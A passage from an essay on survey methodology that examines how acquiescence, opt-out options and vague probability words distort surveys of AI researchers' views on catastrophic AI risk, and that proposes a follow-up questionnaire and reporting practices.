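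The findings on education are more confusing. Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as decades of earlier work had found. Cruz and colleagues noticed that 14 respondents had an education level of −3105, a code for "none of the above". When Hill and Roberts (2025) removed those values in a correction, the most educated people seemed to acquiesce most. Cruz and colleagues found no relationship between education and acquiescence on the better platform, and no correlation between acquiescence and political knowledge on either. A doctorate therefore may not protect AI researchers from acquiescence. But five points is a better guess for them than twelve, because they have less reason to lie about who they are or to rush through surveys for money.

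Hill and Roberts suggest averaging the estimates from the two versions. If the habit of agreeing affects both versions equally, this average is the true share, and an estimate from the original wording alone is too high by half the gap. The table applies this correction to surveys of AI researchers.

| Result | As reported | With a 5-point gap | With a 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey: catastrophe is plausible | 36% | 33.5% | 30% |
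| Field: risks are overstated | 43% | 40.5% | 37% |
| Field: researchers should be concerned | 77% | 74.5% | 71% |
| Field: smallest possible share agreeing with both | 20% | 15% | 8% |

Acquiescence inflates agreement with whatever a statement claims, so it makes researchers look more worried when the statement says that a catastrophe is plausible and less worried when it says that the risks are overstated. The overlap in Field's survey is the result here most sensitive to acquiescence, because both of the percentages it depends on are inflated, but neither gap removes the overlap.

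Acquiescence also explains little of the surprising finding that 47.9% of Americans agreed that AI is "likely to cause human extinction". Correcting for a 12-point gap would still leave about 42%.

Asking for a number doesn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Roberts also asked some respondents for probabilities, and found that people gave a claim a higher probability when asked about it directly than answers about the opposite claim implied. If AI researchers do the same, asking for the chance that AI causes extinction will produce a higher estimate of that risk than asking for the chance that it doesn't. AI Impacts' five-outcome question should be less affected, since it presents good and bad outcomes together. That may be another reason why it produced lower estimates than the questions about extinction alone.

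### Offering "don't know" or a midpoint

In late 2022, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies (*Estimating public opinion from surveys*, 2024). A random half could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. People with the "don't know" option declined to take a side 15% of the time. Those without it skipped 10 times in 19,240, or 0.05%.

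Few researchers skipped AI Impacts' questions about extinction, but this is very weak evidence that they had a view. One of the Americans answered "don't know" about the estate tax and was then asked again without that option. This person wrote that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

The share of people who chose "don't know" varied by subject, from about 6% on some policies to 38.5% on the estate tax. Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it. But among people who took a side, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one point on average, which could be due to chance.

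The average change was small, but changes were larger among people who knew little about politics. On the estate tax, poorly informed people who weren't offered a "don't know" option split almost evenly. Among those who were offered it, only 39% of the people who took a side wanted to keep the tax, a shift of 10 points. Presumably, people with no view guess when they can't choose "don't know". On abortion, a better-known issue, the shift among poorly informed people was 7 points. Well-informed people's answers barely changed on most issues, although about one in ten of them also chose "don't know" when they could.

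Those well-informed people may have had a view but chosen "don't know" because it was easier. Elkjær and Wlezien describe a long-running dispute about this. In 1979, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found many "floaters", who give an opinion unless the survey offers them "don't know". In 2002, Jon Krosnick and his colleagues analysed face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990 and concluded that the option mainly lets people avoid the effort of working out an answer, and that it shrank the usable sample without improving the remaining answers. Elkjær and Wlezien's results suggest that both happen, with guessing more common on obscure issues and avoidance more common among people who know the subject.

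On a catastrophe item, a "don't know" option most affects the share of all respondents who don't agree. Suppose that 15% of researchers have no view and that 36% of the rest agree. With the option, 31% of the whole sample agree and 69% don't, counting those who choose "don't know". Without it, if the people with no view guess at random, 38% agree and 62% don't. An advocate could report the first result as evidence of lower concern, even though opinions are the same in both cases. Guessing should be rarer among AI researchers than it was on the estate tax, but many of AI Impacts' respondents had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines.

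Offering a midpoint can have an even larger effect. In *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, Suzer Gurtekin (2022) reports that between 11% and 49% of people in telephone surveys choose a middle answer when the interviewer offers it but would not volunteer it otherwise. In *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) also found a substantial increase in neutral answers across six split-ballot experiments.

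If the NLP survey had offered a midpoint that drew 11% to 49% of people equally from both sides, the 36% would have fallen to between 32% and 18%. The lower figure is unlikely, because undecided people could already choose one of the survey's "weakly" answers. Field's survey had a midpoint, which about 9% to 38% of respondents chose. If he had left it out and they had split evenly, between 47% and 62% would have called the risks overstated, and the headline could have been that most experts consider the risks overstated.

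People who pick the middle option are not all neutral. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports that survey designers suspect it also attracts people with no opinion and people who lean one way but don't want the effort of deciding. Conversely, people with mixed or neutral feelings sometimes choose "don't know" when the scale has no middle option, one of the reasons other than ignorance that *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists for that answer. This may have happened in the NLP survey, which had no midpoint.

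### The numbers people attach to probability words

The most extensive experiments on probability words use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven expressions, such as more than 90% for "very likely". The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how the public understood these expressions by asking 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each conveyed, according to the climate news site DeSmog.

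*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, later extended the research to 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University's summary, the vast majority of people read "very likely" as a probability of around 70%, and only a small minority put it above 90%. People generally read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to even odds than the IPCC intends.

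Some of that pull towards the middle may come from careless answers more than from the words. Someone who reads "very likely" as 95% can err by at most 5 points upwards but by up to 95 downwards, so careless answers lower the average.

Printing numbers beside the words helped considerably. Fordham University reports that it doubled the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definition for the most extreme expressions, though most readings could still fall outside the range if that share was small to begin with. Where the numbers appear may also matter, because readers often ignore a separate guide. In an experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of showing the number ranges that US intelligence agencies attach to such words.

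These results apply only partly to AI surveys. The participants were members of the public, and they estimated what a writer meant rather than deciding whether to agree. Someone who thinks "very likely" conveys 70% might still agree that an event is "very likely" when they give it a 60% chance. The IPCC's expressions also don't include "plausible" or "could". But IPCC readers disagree even about officially defined words, and AI researchers have no official definition of "plausible" to refer to. Their training in probability doesn't help them guess which number the survey's author had in mind.

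How this affects agreement with a catastrophe item depends on the word. If researchers also read "very likely" as about 70%, more of them will agree that a catastrophe is very likely than the author intended. For "plausible", the main effect is that thresholds vary widely, which makes a "disagree" less informative but doesn't shift the total in a known direction.

People's readings of the IPCC's probability words vary with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. If the same were true of AI researchers, their opinions about AI would affect how likely an outcome must be before they call it "plausible". Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, but the one who dislikes talk of AI doom might take "plausible" to mean a higher probability and disagree that catastrophe is plausible. The survey would then exaggerate how far apart they are.

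In some experiments, people used "possible" for the top of a range, such as the longest time that a battery might last. If AI researchers treat "could" the same way, more of them will agree with a survey item saying that AI could cause a catastrophe. The tendency has limits. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen found that people making predictions from a chart of past results mostly preferred outcomes in the middle.

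Word choice also matters when journalists describe the people who disagreed. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that "unlikely" may lead readers to doubt the evidence behind a forecast and the scientific consensus on it. A newspaper that changes "did not agree that a catastrophe is plausible" to "think a catastrophe unlikely" may therefore make readers think that researchers have examined the case for the danger and found it weak.

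### Whether severity changes the meaning of a word

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* reports that people attach different numbers to the same probability word depending on how common the event seems and, separately, on how severe it is. They tend to read the word as a higher probability when the event is more severe.

Psychologists have offered two explanations for this effect. A severe event may draw people's attention to the higher probabilities that a word could cover. Or people may suspect that the speaker is being tactful, as when a doctor seems to soften bad news by calling a serious complication "possible". If tact is the main cause, the effect should largely disappear in AI surveys, because nobody is breaking bad news to the respondents.

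If the effect carries over, it would lower agreement with a catastrophe item. A researcher might call mass unemployment "plausible" at a 15% chance, but call something as bad as a nuclear war "plausible" only at 30% or more. That would explain part of the gap between NLP researchers' agreement about economic upheaval (73%) and about catastrophe (36%).

An event's apparent rarity has the opposite effect, because people read a probability word as a lower number when the event seems rare. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, so a researcher might take "plausible" to mean 30% for a recession but only 5% for such a catastrophe, and agree more readily that the catastrophe is plausible. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for AI catastrophe, among either experts or the public.

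## Survey designs that separate disagreement from uncertainty

People who disagree with a statement about AI catastrophe may think the catastrophe very unlikely, have no view, or object to the wording. A survey can find out which by asking a few more questions. The questionnaire below does this for the invented statement used earlier:

> It is plausible that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a billion people before 2100.

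### The five questions

> 1. Is the statement clear enough for you to judge whether it is true?
>
> Yes / Only if I choose my own meaning for part of it / No
>
> If you didn't answer "yes", which words are unclear?

This question identifies people who reject a premise or the causal wording, for example because they think "AI" is too vague or that only people can cause a disaster. The NLP survey had a "question is ill-posed" box for them, but such a box probably misses many. On three statements about whether language models understand language, many respondents commented that they would have preferred a definition of "understand", but Michael and colleagues report that only 3–5% ticked "ill-posed". The middle answer is for people who find a statement unclear but would answer it anyway.

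> 2. Do you have a view on how likely such a disaster is?
>
> Yes, I had one before today / Yes, but I formed it just now / I have thought about it and don't believe anyone can tell / No

The last answer is for people with no view, and the second-to-last is for people who have suspended judgement, an option the NLP survey did not offer. Both groups still see the next question because some of them will have a number in mind.

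> 3. What is the probability that, before 1 January 2100, more than one billion people will die within a five-year period in a disaster that would not have happened without AI? Count the disaster whether AI systems acted on their own or people used them, and whoever you think is to blame. Allow for anything governments and companies may do to prevent it. Answer as a percentage, with as many decimals as you like, or as "1 in X". If you would rather not give a probability, please say why.

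Respondents who declined to endorse the claim only because they have a high threshold for endorsement will give a substantial number here, as will those who expect a war fought with automated weapons but blame the generals rather than the AI. The form should show each answer as both a percentage and a frequency, so that a respondent who types 0.01% also sees "1 in 10,000", and it should not force anyone to choose between 0% and 1%.

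The definition is long because estimates based on short definitions can't be compared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists five well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom", which range from 46% to almost 100%. It notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

> 4. What are the lowest and highest probabilities that you would find reasonable for this disaster?

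Asking respondents for a range as well as a single estimate shows how firmly they hold that estimate. Of two people who answer 8%, one may accept anything from 6% to 10% and the other anything from 0.1% to 50%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar procedure to reduce experts' overconfidence, taken from a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In the usual version, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the lowest and highest values first discourages people from settling on a number and adding a little on either side, so a survey could reasonably swap questions 3 and 4. The confidence step is less useful here because nobody will ever observe the "true" probability of a single disaster.

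A quicker alternative is to ask people how confident they are in their forecast. When *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* did this on a scale from 0% to 100%, the median answer among AI researchers was 51%. But if someone is 51% confident in a forecast of 8%, we still don't know whether they would also accept a forecast of 20%.

> 5. Do you agree with the statement at the top of the page?
>
> Agree / Neither agree nor disagree / Disagree / Don't know

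Together with question 3, this vote helps reveal endorsement thresholds, which earlier surveys left unknown. A person who answers 8% and disagrees has a threshold above 8%, unless they disagreed for another reason. If 100 people put the probability at about 10% and 30 of them agree, then about 30% of that group have a threshold of 10% or lower. Repeating this calculation for people who answer about 1%, 5% and 50% would show how people use the word "plausible", and analysts could apply the result to older surveys that used the same word with similar respondents.

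Some pairs of answers will look odd, such as a 60% chance with "disagree" or a one-in-a-million chance with "agree". These respondents may be signalling which camp they belong to, or they may have misread something. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, but an optional comment box would help.

### Five people who disagreed

These five invented respondents all ticked "disagree" in answer to question 5.

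| Respondent | Clear enough? | Has a view? | Best probability | Reasonable range | Reason for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes, before today | 0.01% | 0.001% to 0.1% | Thinks the disaster very unlikely |
| Ben | Yes | Yes, before today | 8% | 5% to 12% | Calls something "plausible" only if it is nearly as likely as not |
| Chitra | Yes | Thinks nobody can tell | 10% | 0.1% to 60% | Won't endorse a claim that nobody can judge |
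| David | Yes | No | None | None | Found "disagree" the safer answer |
| Elena | No, because of "AI will cause" | Yes, before today | 30% | 20% to 40% | Would blame people, not AI |

A survey that recorded only the vote would show that all five disagreed. Yet the four who gave a number put the chance of a billion deaths at 12% on average, and only Anna dismisses the risk. Anna, Ben, Chitra and Elena all think the disaster is less likely than not, but Elena is probably more worried than many people who agreed. David, who gave no number, should not appear in any count of who finds the disaster probable or improbable.

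### Experiments to build in

Answering questions 1 to 4 could change how people vote. A random half of the sample should vote after seeing only the statement, and the other half should vote after answering the questions. Nobody should be able to change an earlier answer. The first half's votes can be compared with those in an ordinary agree/disagree survey. If the second half agree much less often, working out a probability probably made some people less willing to agree.

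A survey could also vary the word "plausible" by randomly assigning respondents to three equal groups, which would vote on the same statement beginning with "It is possible that", "It is plausible that" or "It is likely that". Everyone answers the same question 3, and the groups should have about the same beliefs, so a large difference in agreement would come from the word.

Some respondents should see a reversed statement, "It is not plausible that AI will cause" the disaster. Suppose 36% agree with the original and only 30% disagree with the reversed version. If acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, explains the gap, the average of 33% is a better estimate than either figure.

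A severity ladder identifies people who reject a statement but would have agreed with a milder one. It repeats question 3 for disasters that kill more than a million people, more than 100 million, more than a billion, and everyone. Ben might answer 25%, 14%, 8% and 1%. The probabilities should never rise with the death toll, so the ladder also catches careless answers. Half of the respondents should start with the mildest disaster and half with the worst, in case the first answer pulls the others towards it.

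Finally, a random half of respondents should see example odds before question 3, ranging from a coin toss to a death by lightning. In the study where college graduates' estimates fell sharply, the examples and the "1 in X" format were shown together. Here both halves can use either format, so any difference between them would come from the examples.

### How many people this takes

Suppose that 36% agree with the original wording, as in the NLP survey, and that researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 46% under a different wording. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the wording makes no difference, and want an 80% chance of finding the ten-point shift if it is real. The number of people needed for each version is

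*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.36 and 0.46 this gives

7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2484) / 0.01 ≈ 375.

Smaller shifts require many more people.

| Shift to detect | People per version | Invitations for two versions, if 15% respond |
|---|---|---|
| 36% to 41% | About 1,480 | About 19,700 |
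| 36% to 46% | About 375 | About 5,000 |
| 36% to 51% | About 170 | About 2,200 |

The 375 are people who take a side. If 15% choose an opt-out answer, each version needs about 440.

The NLP survey's 327 respondents would have been too few for even one version. Splitting them in half could have revealed a shift of about 15 points but would probably have missed a 10-point shift. The random negated versions that Michael and colleagues considered would therefore have revealed only a large effect. AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents in 2023 would have been enough for seven versions.

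The same 750 people can serve for all three experiments if separate coin tosses decide the order, the direction of the statement and the example odds for each person. Testing whether one change strengthens the effect of another takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size. Running many comparisons also produces more false alarms, so researchers should decide in advance which one matters most.

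### The Centre for the Governance of AI's survey

No survey has used this whole questionnaire, but two have used parts of it. The first, run in spring 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked what AI companies should do. Its answers show why "neither" and "don't know" need separate boxes. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited responded. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about companies trying to build AGI, on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and a separate "I don't know" option.

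A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. The exception was notifying other labs before deploying powerful models. The published percentages imply that 38 people answered this optional item.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 16 | 42% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11 | 29% |
| Disagree | 5 | 13% |
| I don't know | 6 | 16% |

Most respondents did not endorse the practice, but fewer than a quarter of those who did not endorse it disagreed with it. If GovAI had reported only the share who agreed, readers could easily have concluded that most experts opposed the practice.

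Respondents also used the two opt-out answers differently. When asked whether companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a formal system for managing an organisation's risks, 25.5% answered "I don't know" and 11.8% "neither". "Neither" was the more common answer on notifying other labs, possibly because many AI experts are unfamiliar with risk management frameworks, while notifying a competitor is easy to understand but some are torn about it. A single "unsure" option would have made the responses look similar, with 37% choosing it for the framework and 45% for notifying other labs.

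The survey has weaknesses as a model for measuring disagreement. The mean ratings exclude everyone who answered "I don't know", so the mean for risk management covers only 38 of the 51 experts. Respondents had roughly 15 seconds per statement, even less than in the NLP survey. *New Survey*, a summary on GovAI's website, prints all 50 statements in full. Nearly all are in favour of some precaution, and the survey included no reversed versions. Acquiescence may therefore have contributed to the low rate of disagreement (4.5% of all ratings), although experts chosen for their work on AI safety and governance would probably have supported most of these precautions anyway.

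### The 2026 Delphi study

The second precedent, a Delphi study, is closer to question 3 and the severity ladder. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

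For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
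| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Dividing the points among severity levels lets an expert report a small chance of catastrophe alongside a large chance of lesser harm. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%, assuming no new precautions. The gap may be partly due to chance, but a single rating from 1 to 5 could not have shown it.

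The levels work less well as a scale of severity, because each mixes different kinds of harm. An expert could give "catastrophic" 20 points because they expected a $100 billion loss and no deaths. So the 21.5% is not the probability of a million deaths, and it would be wrong to compare it with estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equally severe, and that a $50 billion loss falls into a gap between two levels. The gap appeared when the team raised the original $10 billion threshold for catastrophe, which six experts had found too low when they tried out the survey while thinking aloud. A scale that counts only deaths avoids both problems but ignores everything else people might mean by a catastrophe.

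In any survey about AI risk, a low rating does not necessarily mean that experts think the risk is unimportant. One of the 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. This risk received low severity ratings, but none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to AI systems, and several experts wrote that their rating reflected uncertainty about the framing. The researchers left this risk out of their main figures and caution readers against concluding from its low ratings that the experts dismissed it.

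In their written comments, experts gave other reasons for low ratings. One rated the lack of transparency in AI systems as unlikely to cause harm because its bad effects were "better captured by follow-on risks" elsewhere on the list. Another was more than 99.999% sure that the AI welfare risk was nothing, but thought that if they were wrong, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Both ratings look like dismissals in a table of averages, but neither expert necessarily thinks the problem can be ignored.

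The study asked experts to name their areas of expertise and rate only the risks in those areas, so that people with no view would not have to give ratings. Between 34 and 163 experts qualified to rate each risk. This is efficient, but Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Question 2 instead keeps everyone in the survey, so analysts can compare those who had a view with those who did not.

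Once panelists see the panel's earlier results, their opinions are no longer independent. Later rounds help people who misunderstood a definition correct themselves, but a survey meant to measure what researchers already think should report the first round.

### Three objections to asking for numbers

The first problem is that numbers give false precision. Someone who writes 8% could usually just as well have written 7% or 12%, but reporting that experts give a "median of 8%" makes such estimates look like measurements. Reporting broad bands and the ranges from question 4 solves most of this problem. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

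A stronger version of the objection is that the number may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as at least one of the graduates' two answers seems to have been, so the vote might be the steadier measure. A person can be quite sure that they aren't very worried without knowing whether that means 2% or one in a million. Researchers can test this with the example odds. If the odds cut the median from 5% to 0.1% but leave the votes unchanged, the votes don't depend much on the numbers, and analysts should stop inferring thresholds from them.

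The second objection is that long surveys lose respondents. In the Delphi study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, even though they had to assess the chance of harm under two scenarios and rate the vulnerability of 14 industries. That is encouraging, but many participants became co-authors of the paper, a reward few surveys can offer. The 79% figure also leaves out people who never started. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey.

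Asking about fewer statements leaves room for follow-up questions. Four follow-up questions on each of the NLP survey's 32 statements would have added 128 answers, which is too many. Asking them only about the catastrophe statement would have added four. Surveys that need many statements can show each person a random selection. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* showed each respondent seven of 14 policy statements, which shortened the survey but halved the sample for each statement.

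The third objection is that probabilities make no sense for an event with no precedent. Experts who think this may be right, and a survey should not force them to give a number. Question 3 lets them decline and say why. They could instead compare risks, for example by saying whether a billion deaths from AI before 2100 is more or less likely than a billion deaths from a pandemic that AI had no part in. Some will refuse to do that too, and the report should give their votes separately.

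Their refusal also limits what the median shows. Suppose that 20% of respondents give no number. If all of them would have given lower numbers than everyone who answered, the median for the whole group would be at the 37.5th percentile of the answers, since (50 − 20) / 80 = 0.375. If all of them would have given higher numbers, it would be at the 62.5th percentile. Reporting the answers at both percentiles shows readers how much the refusals could matter. In AI Impacts' surveys, where answers bunch at round numbers, the two might be the same or nearly so.

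### When agree or disagree is enough

An agree/disagree item works well when researchers want to measure the position itself. GovAI wanted to know which safety practices experts support, so asking for the probability that a company should commission an outside audit would not have made sense. Agree/disagree items also suit surveys that ask whether people would sign a public statement. People may still decline for reasons the survey doesn't record, so a neutral answer and a "don't know" are worth including.

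Repeating an old item unchanged is also reasonable. If the respondents and their thresholds are similar in both surveys, a rise in agreement indicates that concern has grown, but not by how much. Changing the wording would make the new result better on its own but useless for comparison, so a survey with enough respondents should give the old version to a random half and the new version to the rest.

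A very weak statement, such as one that begins "It is possible that", also does not need a number if respondents can choose "don't know", since rejecting it already suggests a credence close to zero. A survey such as Michael and colleagues', which compares people's opinions with their guesses about each other's, needs a vote that is easy to guess. Even so, adding a number to the one or two statements most likely to be reported in newspapers would not have undermined that comparison.

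### Reporting the results

Researchers and journalists can prevent many misreadings by reporting four things.

- **The exact wording.** This includes the answer options, any definitions and whatever respondents saw just before the question. Kestin and Soares quote the AI Impacts question that they adapted and say what they added, so readers can see that the two results answer different questions. A short heading such as "nuclear-level catastrophe" should never replace the statement.
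- **The full distribution.** For a vote, that means every answer option separately, with "weakly disagree" and "disagree" apart. For probabilities, it means the median, the middle half of the answers and the share in each band, preferably with the anonymised data.
- **The opt-out share.** "Neither", "don't know", "the question is unclear" and skipped answers each need their own figure.
- **The denominator.** The 16 experts who thought AI companies should notify other labs were 31% of all 51 respondents, 42% of those who answered the item, 50% of those who gave a rating and 76% of those who took a side. All four percentages are correct, and a writer who chooses one without saying which can make the practice look unpopular or widely accepted.

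A newspaper can report all of this in a short paragraph, such as this one with invented results: "We asked 5,000 AI researchers whether it is 'plausible that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a billion people before 2100', and 800 answered. Of these, 33% agreed, 47% disagreed and 20% took no side. Half of those who disagreed put the chance at 2% or more."
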